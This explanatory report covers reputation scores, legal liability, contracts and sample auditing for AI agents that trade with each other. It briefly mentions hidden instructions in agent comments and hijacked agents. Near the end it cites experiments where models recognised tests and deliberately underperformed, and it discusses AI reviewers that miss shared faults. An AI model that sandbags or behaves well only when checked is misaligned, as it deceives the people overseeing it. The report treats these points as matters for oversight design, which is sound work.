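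Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed average, a fixed scale for each kind of rating and a limit on each reviewer's influence. They also recommend linking feedback to a payment or task that others can verify, and grouping accounts with the same source of funds. For the labelling deal, the closing record that both firms signed would be better evidence than a payment, because it shows how the order ended.

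Use of the registries has continued to grow, but how much they are used is uncertain. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks on 3 August. However, it lists only 11,705 records on BNB Smart Chain, fewer than half the number Xiong and colleagues counted there in May.

An alternative is to rate suppliers by who has paid them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Circle, used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million in total. It scores a supplier by the chains of payments that connect it to suppliers the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. That is a far better defence than a fee of less than a cent, but a payment doesn't show that the supplier delivered, so an advance for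 a batch that never arrived could count in the supplier's favour.

### Experiments with language-model agents

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) also tests whether agents cooperate more when they share information about one another. In its system, RepuNet, each agent judges after an encounter whether it is satisfied with the other's behaviour, then decides whether to gossip about it. If so, it picks a listener from its own record of relationships and reputations. Agents use the resulting scores to decide whom to keep dealing with.

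*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises RepuNet for including altruistic agents from the start. It makes a similar objection to a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which successive generations of agents played a game where they could donate to each other. Cooperation emerged but depended on favourable starting conditions. These objections matter for commerce because a company can't assume some of its counterparties' agents will be altruistic. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* studies agents that are all self-interested and exchange open-ended comments instead of scores.

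A comment can include facts that a number leaves out, for example, that batch six was late because the retailer's own server was down. Like any other message, a comment can also contain hidden instructions.

Gossip also spreads mistakes. If the retailer's agent misreads the contract, it may sincerely complain about a supplier that did nothing wrong, and listeners who have never dealt with that supplier can't tell that the complaint is mistaken. In a market, agents may also have a reason to lie, such as driving other buyers away from a supplier with limited capacity. The ERC-8004 records show how much doubtful feedback can accumulate when posting it costs almost nothing. Games with sincere gossip are therefore weak evidence that reputation would work among competing firms.

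Reports also need to distinguish a breach from a justified response to one. In Friedman and Resnick's model, a player who cheats when the rules call for it stays in good standing. Likewise, a retailer that lawfully withholds payment because the supplier stopped delivering should not get a bad report.

### What a score hides

**Changes to an agent's model.** ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the beta approach treats a party's chance of success as fixed over time. If the supplier replaces its agent's model, its 48 good reports describe a different system. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should include its name, its operator and its model or software version. Buyers could then give the old record less weight after a change. At one-tenth weight, for example, 48 good and 2 bad reports become 4.8 and 0.2, and the score falls from 0.94 to 0.83. The reduction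 should apply only to substantial changes, because otherwise a firm that updates its agent every week would keep losing most of its record.

A seller can build a good rating through small deals and then use it to attempt a large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before completing the purchase.

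A supplier could do the same by completing 48 orders at $10 each and then keeping $5,000 for an order it never delivers. If every order counts equally, the supplier's score falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting reports by the value of the deal. If each $10 counts as one report, the score falls to 0.09, but by then the buyer has already lost the $5,000. To prevent the first loss, the buyer has to limit the amount it puts at risk. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a general reputation score doesn't set this limit. A purchasing agent could require escrow for any order much larger than those the supplier has already completed.

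**Missing negative reports.** Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting some in return. One buyer received a refund larger than the purchase price, with a request not to post a negative comment. A supplier that breaks 10 out of 50 deals should score 0.79, but if only two of the ten victims report it, it scores 0.93, almost the same as the reliable supplier. A service can reduce retaliation by publishing both sides' reports at the same time. It could also generate reports automatically from the signed log, so that nobody has to volunteer a complaint.

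**Faulty tests.** The supplier whose labels are 96% accurate will fail about 18% of the 200-label checks by chance. After 50 batches, it can expect 41 good reports and 9 bad ones, for a score of 0.81, even though its work is better than the standard. A buyer that knew only the score would probably choose another supplier.

### Rulings and corrections

Under ERC-8004, only the reviewer can revoke a review. Anyone can attach a response, such as proof of a refund, but responses do not affect the registry's average. A supplier with an unjust review therefore depends on the reviewer to revoke it. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) lists 980 feedback records, and no reviewer had revoked any of them.

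A reputation service should instead accept rulings from the adjudicator that the two firms named in their agreement. The log's outcomes could translate into reports as follows:

| Outcome for batch six | Effect on the supplier's score |
|---|---|
| Dispute still open | None yet, but buyers can see that a dispute exists |
| Ruling for the retailer | One bad report |
| Ruling for the supplier | One good report in place of the bad one |
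| Payment split because both were at fault | Part good and part bad, according to each side's share of the blame |
| Retailer no longer needed the batch and released it | None |
| Supplier paid the agreed exit price | None, but buyers can see how often it leaves |

A supplier could hide bad reports for months by disputing all of them, so a disputed report should count again if the supplier misses a deadline in the procedure. The service should also give less weight to a reviewer that repeatedly loses disputes.

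One ruling may require corrections to many entries. If the unreliable supplier's eight bad reports all came from the same faulty test, correcting them would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.92. As in the delivery log, each correction is a new entry that refers to the old one, so the software that calculates the score has to follow the reference.

The outcomes of some disputes could go into an agent's score with little human judgement. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentChain, which settles disputes over computing jobs by narrowing the disagreement to a single step. A job with four billion steps takes 11 rounds. The developer says AgentChain fits ERC-8004's Validation Registry. It would not help with a dispute over whether a camping stove is kitchenware, because AgentChain needs a step that a program can check.

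### When old entries should lapse

Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of old reports with a *forgetting factor*, a number between 0 and 1. The service multiplies its totals of good and bad reports by this factor before adding each new report. Suppose a supplier has 48 good reports, then changes its model and gets five bad ones. Its score would be 0.89 without forgetting but 0.57 with a factor of 0.9, which gives buyers a much clearer warning.

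The same factor would let a dishonest agent hide a fraud by completing many small deals afterward. With a factor of 0.9, a bad report keeps only 12% of its weight after 20 more reports, and an agent could complete 20 tiny deals in an afternoon. Entries should therefore lose weight with time instead of with the number of later deals, and reports on large deals should still count for more. A perfect record also can't score above 0.92 with this factor, so buyers should not compare scores from services that discount old reports at different rates.

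How long an entry should last depends on what it shows. A late batch from two years ago reveals little about an agent that has since changed its model, so an entry like that could lapse after a year. A ruling that the company itself committed fraud should count for longer and carry over to any new agent the company runs. If it lapsed after a year, the company could still come out ahead whenever the fraud earned more than a year of lost orders.

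## Who answers when no person watches each exchange

A bad record may cost a supplier its next order, but it doesn't repay the buyer for the last one. For that, some person or company has to answer for what the agent did. If a manager approves each order, it is fairly clear who that is. If an agent places 500 orders overnight without approval, accountability depends on what the firms arranged beforehand:

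| Condition | Labelling agreement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A person or company stands behind every agent | A certificate links the agent's key to the supplier's legal name | The retailer has a claim but nobody to bring it against |
| Limits exist before the agent acts | $1,000 in total, for 14 days | Nobody can show that the agent went too far |
| Others can check the records | Both firms sign the delivery log | Each firm has only its own account |
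| Someone can intervene | A named employee can suspend the agent at any hour | A fault continues until the money runs out |
| Assets exist to pay for harm | $800 in escrow and a $400 bond | The winner of a dispute collects nothing |

Human intervention is too slow to prevent large losses unless agents also have spending limits. If a faulty agent places 100 orders a minute at $80 each, and the employee on call needs 15 minutes to stop it, the agent will have spent $120,000. A spending cap of $2,000 an hour, enforced by ordinary code, would limit the loss to $2,000.

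### Tying an agent to a company

Identity binding could work as follows for the labelling firm:

1. The firm proves its legal identity to a certifying service, for example with its registration documents.
2. The service signs a certificate that contains the firm's name, its public key and an expiry date.
3. The firm uses its own key to sign a statement that a particular agent instance may act for it, and within what limits.
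4. The retailer's software sends the instance a random number to sign. A valid signature shows that the instance holds the right key now and isn't replaying an old message. The software also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate or the statement.

The service could leave the name out of the certificate and reveal it only after a serious complaint. That might suit a private individual, but the retailer needs to know from the start which company would owe it money. A certificate also doesn't show that the company can pay what it owes. A fraudster can register a new company cheaply, so the retailer still needs escrow or a bond.

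### Contracts that agents make

US law on automated contracts predates language models. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from how people programmed and used the machines, and such a program is a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

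The retailer therefore can't escape an order just because no employee saw it. A message also counts as received once it reaches the system the retailer uses for such messages, even if nobody knows it is there. Ordinary contract law still determines what the terms mean. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition.

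The labelling agreement names New York law, so the firms would have to rely on New York's own law and the federal E-SIGN Act, which has a similar rule for electronic agents.

UETA also lets someone who mistypes an order on a seller's automated system cancel it if the system gave no chance to correct the mistake. The buyer must promptly report the error, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This protection doesn't cover errors by the buyer's own agent. If the retailer's agent orders 100 batches instead of ten, the general law of mistake applies, unless the firms had agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If the retailer followed that procedure and the supplier skipped a step that would have exposed the error, the retailer can cancel.

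The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations trade law body published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), has legal force only in countries that enact it. It attributes an agent's action to a person using the procedure the parties agreed on. If they agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose. Courts can consider who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited from the result. A surprising result alone does not prevent the action from being attributed to that person.

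Attribution doesn't settle who owes what, however. Under an optional article, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. If the retailer's agent offered $8,000 a batch instead of $80, the supplier would have good reason to suspect a mistake. The article would probably not help the hardware buyer whose agent used an outdated $20,000 limit, because the seller had no way to know that the limit had changed.

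### When an agent exceeds its authority

In agency law, the law on acting for someone else, an "agent" must be a person. US law treats a program as an instrument of its user, but courts may still borrow the rules for human representatives. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* defines the two main kinds of authority. A representative has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* if an outsider reasonably believes it may act for the principal and the belief is traceable to something the principal communicated.

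It is unclear what an AI agent "reasonably believes", so its signed mandate is the most practical evidence of actual authority. Apparent authority depends on what the other side saw. Suppose the retailer's agent orders $1,500 of labels despite its $1,000 limit:

| What the supplier saw | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The signed mandate with the $1,000 limit | The order does not bind the retailer |
| A notice from the retailer that this agent buys its data, with no limit | The order binds the retailer |
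| Only the agent's own claim that it had authority | No apparent authority, because the retailer did nothing to support the claim |

A court could instead treat the order as the retailer's own act, since the agent is its tool. The retailer would then have to argue mistake, and its case would again be much stronger if the supplier knew about the limit. Hiding a spending limit, as AP2 mandates allow, therefore protects the retailer's bargaining position but weakens its legal position, because the supplier has less reason to question an excessive order. The retailer could disclose a ceiling for each order and keep its total budget private.

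Companies can also settle these questions by contract. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) propose clauses based on the Model Law. Theirs is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not adopted. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", which lead to different results when the supplier's agent accepts $60 a batch despite a private minimum of $70:

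| An outcome is unexpected if it | The $60 price |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the uses or settings stated in the contract | Unexpected only if the contract states the $70 minimum |
| Is not one the parties could reasonably expect | Probably not unexpected, because $60 is a plausible price |
| Deviates from the settings the user chose | Unexpected, although the retailer could not see the minimum |

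Under the last definition, a supplier that regrets a deal could claim that its agent had broken a secret limit. If the firms choose this definition, each should record a salted hash of its agent's settings before trading starts.

The draft also lets the parties list which systems they may use. Under one option, a firm that switches to an unlisted system is in breach. Under another, the firm bears the legal effects of whatever that system does and must compensate the other party for losses caused by its use.

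### When the payment exceeds the instructions

Even if the buyer and seller agree that an order was a mistake, the buyer's bank may treat the payment as valid. US rules depend on how the buyer paid:

| Payment | Position if the agent exceeded its instructions |
|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The consumer bears the loss until they tell the bank that the agent may no longer pay |
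| Consumer credit card | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed |
| Business payment order or any wire transfer | The customer is generally liable if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

Under Regulation E, as reproduced in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a bank transfer is not "unauthorized" if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to human beings and organisations. An AI agent is neither, so the rule presumably applies to the company that runs the agent. If a consumer runs the agent on their own computer, a bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer.

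A hijacked agent is a harder case, because the consumer never gave the attacker access to the account. If the transfer counts as unauthorised, the bank can hold the consumer liable for part of the amount only if it meets certain conditions, including having already explained the consumer's liability and how to report a problem, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

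None of these rules settles whether the company that provided the agent must compensate its user. A legal alert on Mondaq calls this the main unresolved risk. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was obviously required, and the provider could reply that the user never asked for one. The outcome would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survived.

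The provider could reduce its risk by showing the user the full terms before each purchase, but that would remove much of the reason to use an agent. Large merchants can make the provider accept the risk by contract, but small ones are less likely to have the bargaining power. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which purchasing agents for several companies agree on a maximum price to pay suppliers. A company that deployed one of them could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI provider over who should have prevented the agreement.

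### When the labelling agent hires another agent

Suppose the supplier's agent hires a second firm's agent to label batch six for $45. That agent hires a third firm for $35, and the third firm delivers nothing. The retailer has a contract only with the supplier, so the supplier owes it compensation even though the fault lay two links away. Nobody pays for the missing batch, but each firm loses its expected gain and owes compensation to its own customer:

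| Who has the claim | Against whom | Lost gain | Compensation owed to its own customer | Amount it needs to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Supplier | $40 | None | $40 |
| Supplier | Second firm | $35 | $40 | $75 |
| Second firm | Third firm | $10 | $75 | $85 |

The last column is the batch's $120 value to the retailer minus the price at each link. The firm with the cheapest job therefore has to risk the most, $85 on a job that pays $35. A small specialist may refuse those terms. If it posts only a $20 bond and has no other assets, the second firm is $65 short. If the second firm can't pay either, the supplier bears the loss. The retailer can still collect $40 from the supplier's bond.

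Recovery usually stops at the first firm that has no money, has a cap on its liability or can't be found. The retailer generally can't bring a contract claim against the second firm unless the subcontract gives it that right or the supplier assigns its own claim. The retailer should ask for one of these in advance, in case the supplier becomes insolvent.

Each firm also has to pass on the terms its own customer imposed. The subcontract needs the same acceptance criteria, confidentiality rules and duty to keep logs, and a mandate no wider than the supplier's. Its deadlines must also allow for the time the supplier and the retailer take. Suppose the subcontractor gets paid automatically 24 hours after it delivers. If the supplier takes 12 hours to forward the batch and the retailer takes another 24 to reject it, the supplier learns of the fault 12 hours too late. The subcontract should therefore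 allow at least 36 hours for complaints.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that small misunderstandings can spread down a chain of agents because current agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. They want agents to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it, even when it appears safe. Contracts could support this by extending a supplier's deadline while its agent waits for an answer. Without that extension, asking a sensible question could put the supplier in breach by making it miss the deadline.

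### Who should pay for harm

Contract law already makes the two firms liable to each other without much regard to fault. The choice of liability rule matters more for outsiders, such as customers whose names leak from the product records.

Suppose the supplier faces a 5% chance each year of a leak that does $100,000 of harm. A filter for malicious web pages costs $2,000 a year and reduces the chance to 1%. The filter prevents $4,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying, but some liability rules would give the supplier too little reason to buy it:

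| Rule | Supplier's saving from the filter | Worth $2,000 to the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, supplier can pay in full | $4,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability, supplier has only $20,000 | $800 | No |
| Fault-based liability, victims can prove carelessness 30% of the time | $1,500 | No |
| Compulsory insurance, premium reflects the filter | $4,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance, same premium either way | $0 | No |
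| The agent is a legal entity with $20,000 of its own | $800 | No |

*Strict liability* makes the deployer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. Victims don't have to explain why the agent failed, and the deployer has a reason to look for precautions that a court might not think of. But the deployer may be a small firm that can't inspect or change the model it uses. It would need a right to recover money from a developer whose mistake caused the harm.

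*Fault-based liability* protects a careful firm from paying for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented. In the example, the supplier would owe nothing if it had installed the filter. This works best when courts know what reasonable care involves, but practice for AI agents is still changing quickly. The defendant also holds most of the evidence. UNCITRAL's guide says that existing law could be hard to use because AI outputs are difficult to explain and trace. Making the deployer prove that it was careful would help victims, as would penalties for failing to keep logs.

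Compulsory insurance or a bond ensures that there is money for victims. Insurers can also charge more for risky agents, if they can tell which ones are risky. Shared faults make insurance difficult. If 10,000 insured firms each have an independent 1% chance of a $10,000 loss each year, total claims will usually be close to $1 million a year. If they all use one model that fails everywhere once in a hundred years, claims still average $1 million a year, but they reach $100 million in the year it fails. An insurer could limit how many firms it covers on one model, but some firms might then be unable to get cover. A bond avoids the insurer's problem, but it ties up money and pays only up to its own amount.

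Giving agents legal status would let victims sue the agents themselves. Under current US law, an agent's digital wallet cannot own property or bear liability, according to a law firm's analysis in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a type of company that people would own and AI agents would run. The company could hold assets and appear in court under one name, even after the instance that caused the harm was gone, and it might also give the agents something to lose.

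The main objection is that owners could put a risky agent in an entity with $20,000 and leave victims to bear any loss above that. Ordinary limited companies allow this too, so the objection is an argument for requiring minimum capital or insurance. But lawmakers could impose those requirements on existing companies without creating a new kind of legal entity.

For now, the best combination seems to be strict liability to outsiders, insurance or a bond to back it, and a right to recover from a developer at fault. This combination depends least on victims understanding the agent. The case for it rests on general arguments about incentives, since there is little experience with claims over agents.

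### Checking a sample

If nobody approves each exchange, people can still check some of them. Suppose the supplier's agent bills twice for one batch and gains $80, while the retailer audits a random 5% of payments. The breach loses money on average only if

0.05 × penalty > 80,

so the penalty has to exceed $1,600, twice the value of the whole contract. This includes the $80 that the supplier has to return. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection:

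| Share of payments audited | Penalty needed to deter an $80 breach |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $80 |
| 50% | More than $160 |
| 20% | More than $400 |
| 5% | More than $1,600 |
| 1% | More than $8,000 |

The agreement's $40 bond for each batch is far too small to deter double-billing when the retailer audits only 5% of payments. If a supplier caught double-billing lost $40 and returned the $80, the retailer would have to audit more than two-thirds of payments. If the supplier lost its entire $400 bond, auditing just over one payment in six would be enough.

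Sharing one bond across several exchanges saves money but weakens the deterrent. Suppose the supplier posts $1,600 and bills twice for all ten batches before any audit. It gains $800, and there is a 40% chance that an audit catches at least one of the ten false bills. Its expected loss is about $640, so cheating still pays. The shared bond would have to be about $2,000 to cancel the expected profit.

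Large penalties also hurt honest firms. If the retailer tested 5% of batches and charged $1,600 for each failure, the supplier that fails 18% of its tests by chance would lose an average of $14.40 a batch, almost half its $30 profit. Courts may also refuse to enforce a penalty so far above the loss. If firms use penalties this large at all, they should reserve them for clear deception such as double billing. For other breaches, checking more often is better. Software can compare every invoice with the delivery log at almost no cost, so people can sample the questions that need judgement.

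Random samples find common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a retailer buys 5,000 batches and people check 250 of them, they are almost certain to see at least one fault if 100 batches are faulty. If only five are faulty, the chance is about 23%. The retailer should therefore combine sampling with rules that certain actions always go to a person, such as any order above $500, the first order from a new supplier or any action the retailer can't undo. The software should add up related orders, because an agent can stay below the $500 threshold by placing five $400 orders. A failed check should also lead to more checks. The retailer could, for example, review every exchange with that supplier until 20 in a row are clean.

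### Why an agent may not respond to penalties

The deterrence calculation assumes that whoever decides to breach also expects to pay. A company might compare an $80 gain with a 5% chance of losing $1,600, but its agent may know neither figure. The fine comes out of the company's account, and the agent instance that caused it may no longer be running. In ContractSim, agents broke far fewer contracts when their instructions warned about lost business, so the penalty has to affect the agent's behavior through its instructions, training or software limits.

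Penalties may therefore work mainly by making the company change its agent, which takes time. If the company reviews fines once a month, an agent that makes 1,000 exchanges a day could repeat a breach about 30,000 times before anyone changes its instructions. Automatically suspending the agent after a few confirmed breaches would limit the damage in a way that a larger fine would not.

An agent might also behave well only when it expects a check. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models recognised that they were being tested, and others in which models deliberately did worse on tests. The retailer should choose its sample from real exchanges after the agents have acted, so that nothing in an exchange reveals whether anyone will check it.

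### Reviewers who miss faults

At ten minutes each, 250 reviews take about 42 hours, while checking all 5,000 batches would take about 833 hours. If a company requires approval for everything but doesn't provide enough staff, reviewers will probably click through requests without considering them carefully. Even a conscientious reviewer may stop reading after hundreds of harmless requests. The company can then point to a signature and blame an employee for any action, but the approvals give it little protection.

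Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise well, to people who oversee agents. The right number depends on the task and on how serious mistakes would be. A company can estimate it by planting known faults among the requests a reviewer checks. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20, a 5% audit detects only 3% of breaches, and the penalty needed to deter an $80 breach rises from $1,600 to about $2,670. The company should then give the reviewer fewer cases or more time. It can also require the reviewer to enter a fact from the record, such as the total price, before the approval button works.

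An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose it normally misses 10% of errors, but half of the agent's errors come from a misreading that the reviewer shares. It will miss all of those and 10% of the rest, so 55 of every 100 errors will get through instead of 10. Checking more exchanges with the same reviewer won't find the shared errors.

An AI reviewer might accept the agent's explanation too readily, as METR's AI analysts did, so it should work from the original mandate and the counterparty's records before seeing that explanation. Using a model from another developer as the reviewer may help, although it can still share some of the agent's faults. People should also check a random sample of the actions the reviewer approved, because it will not flag errors that come from a fault it shares with the agent.
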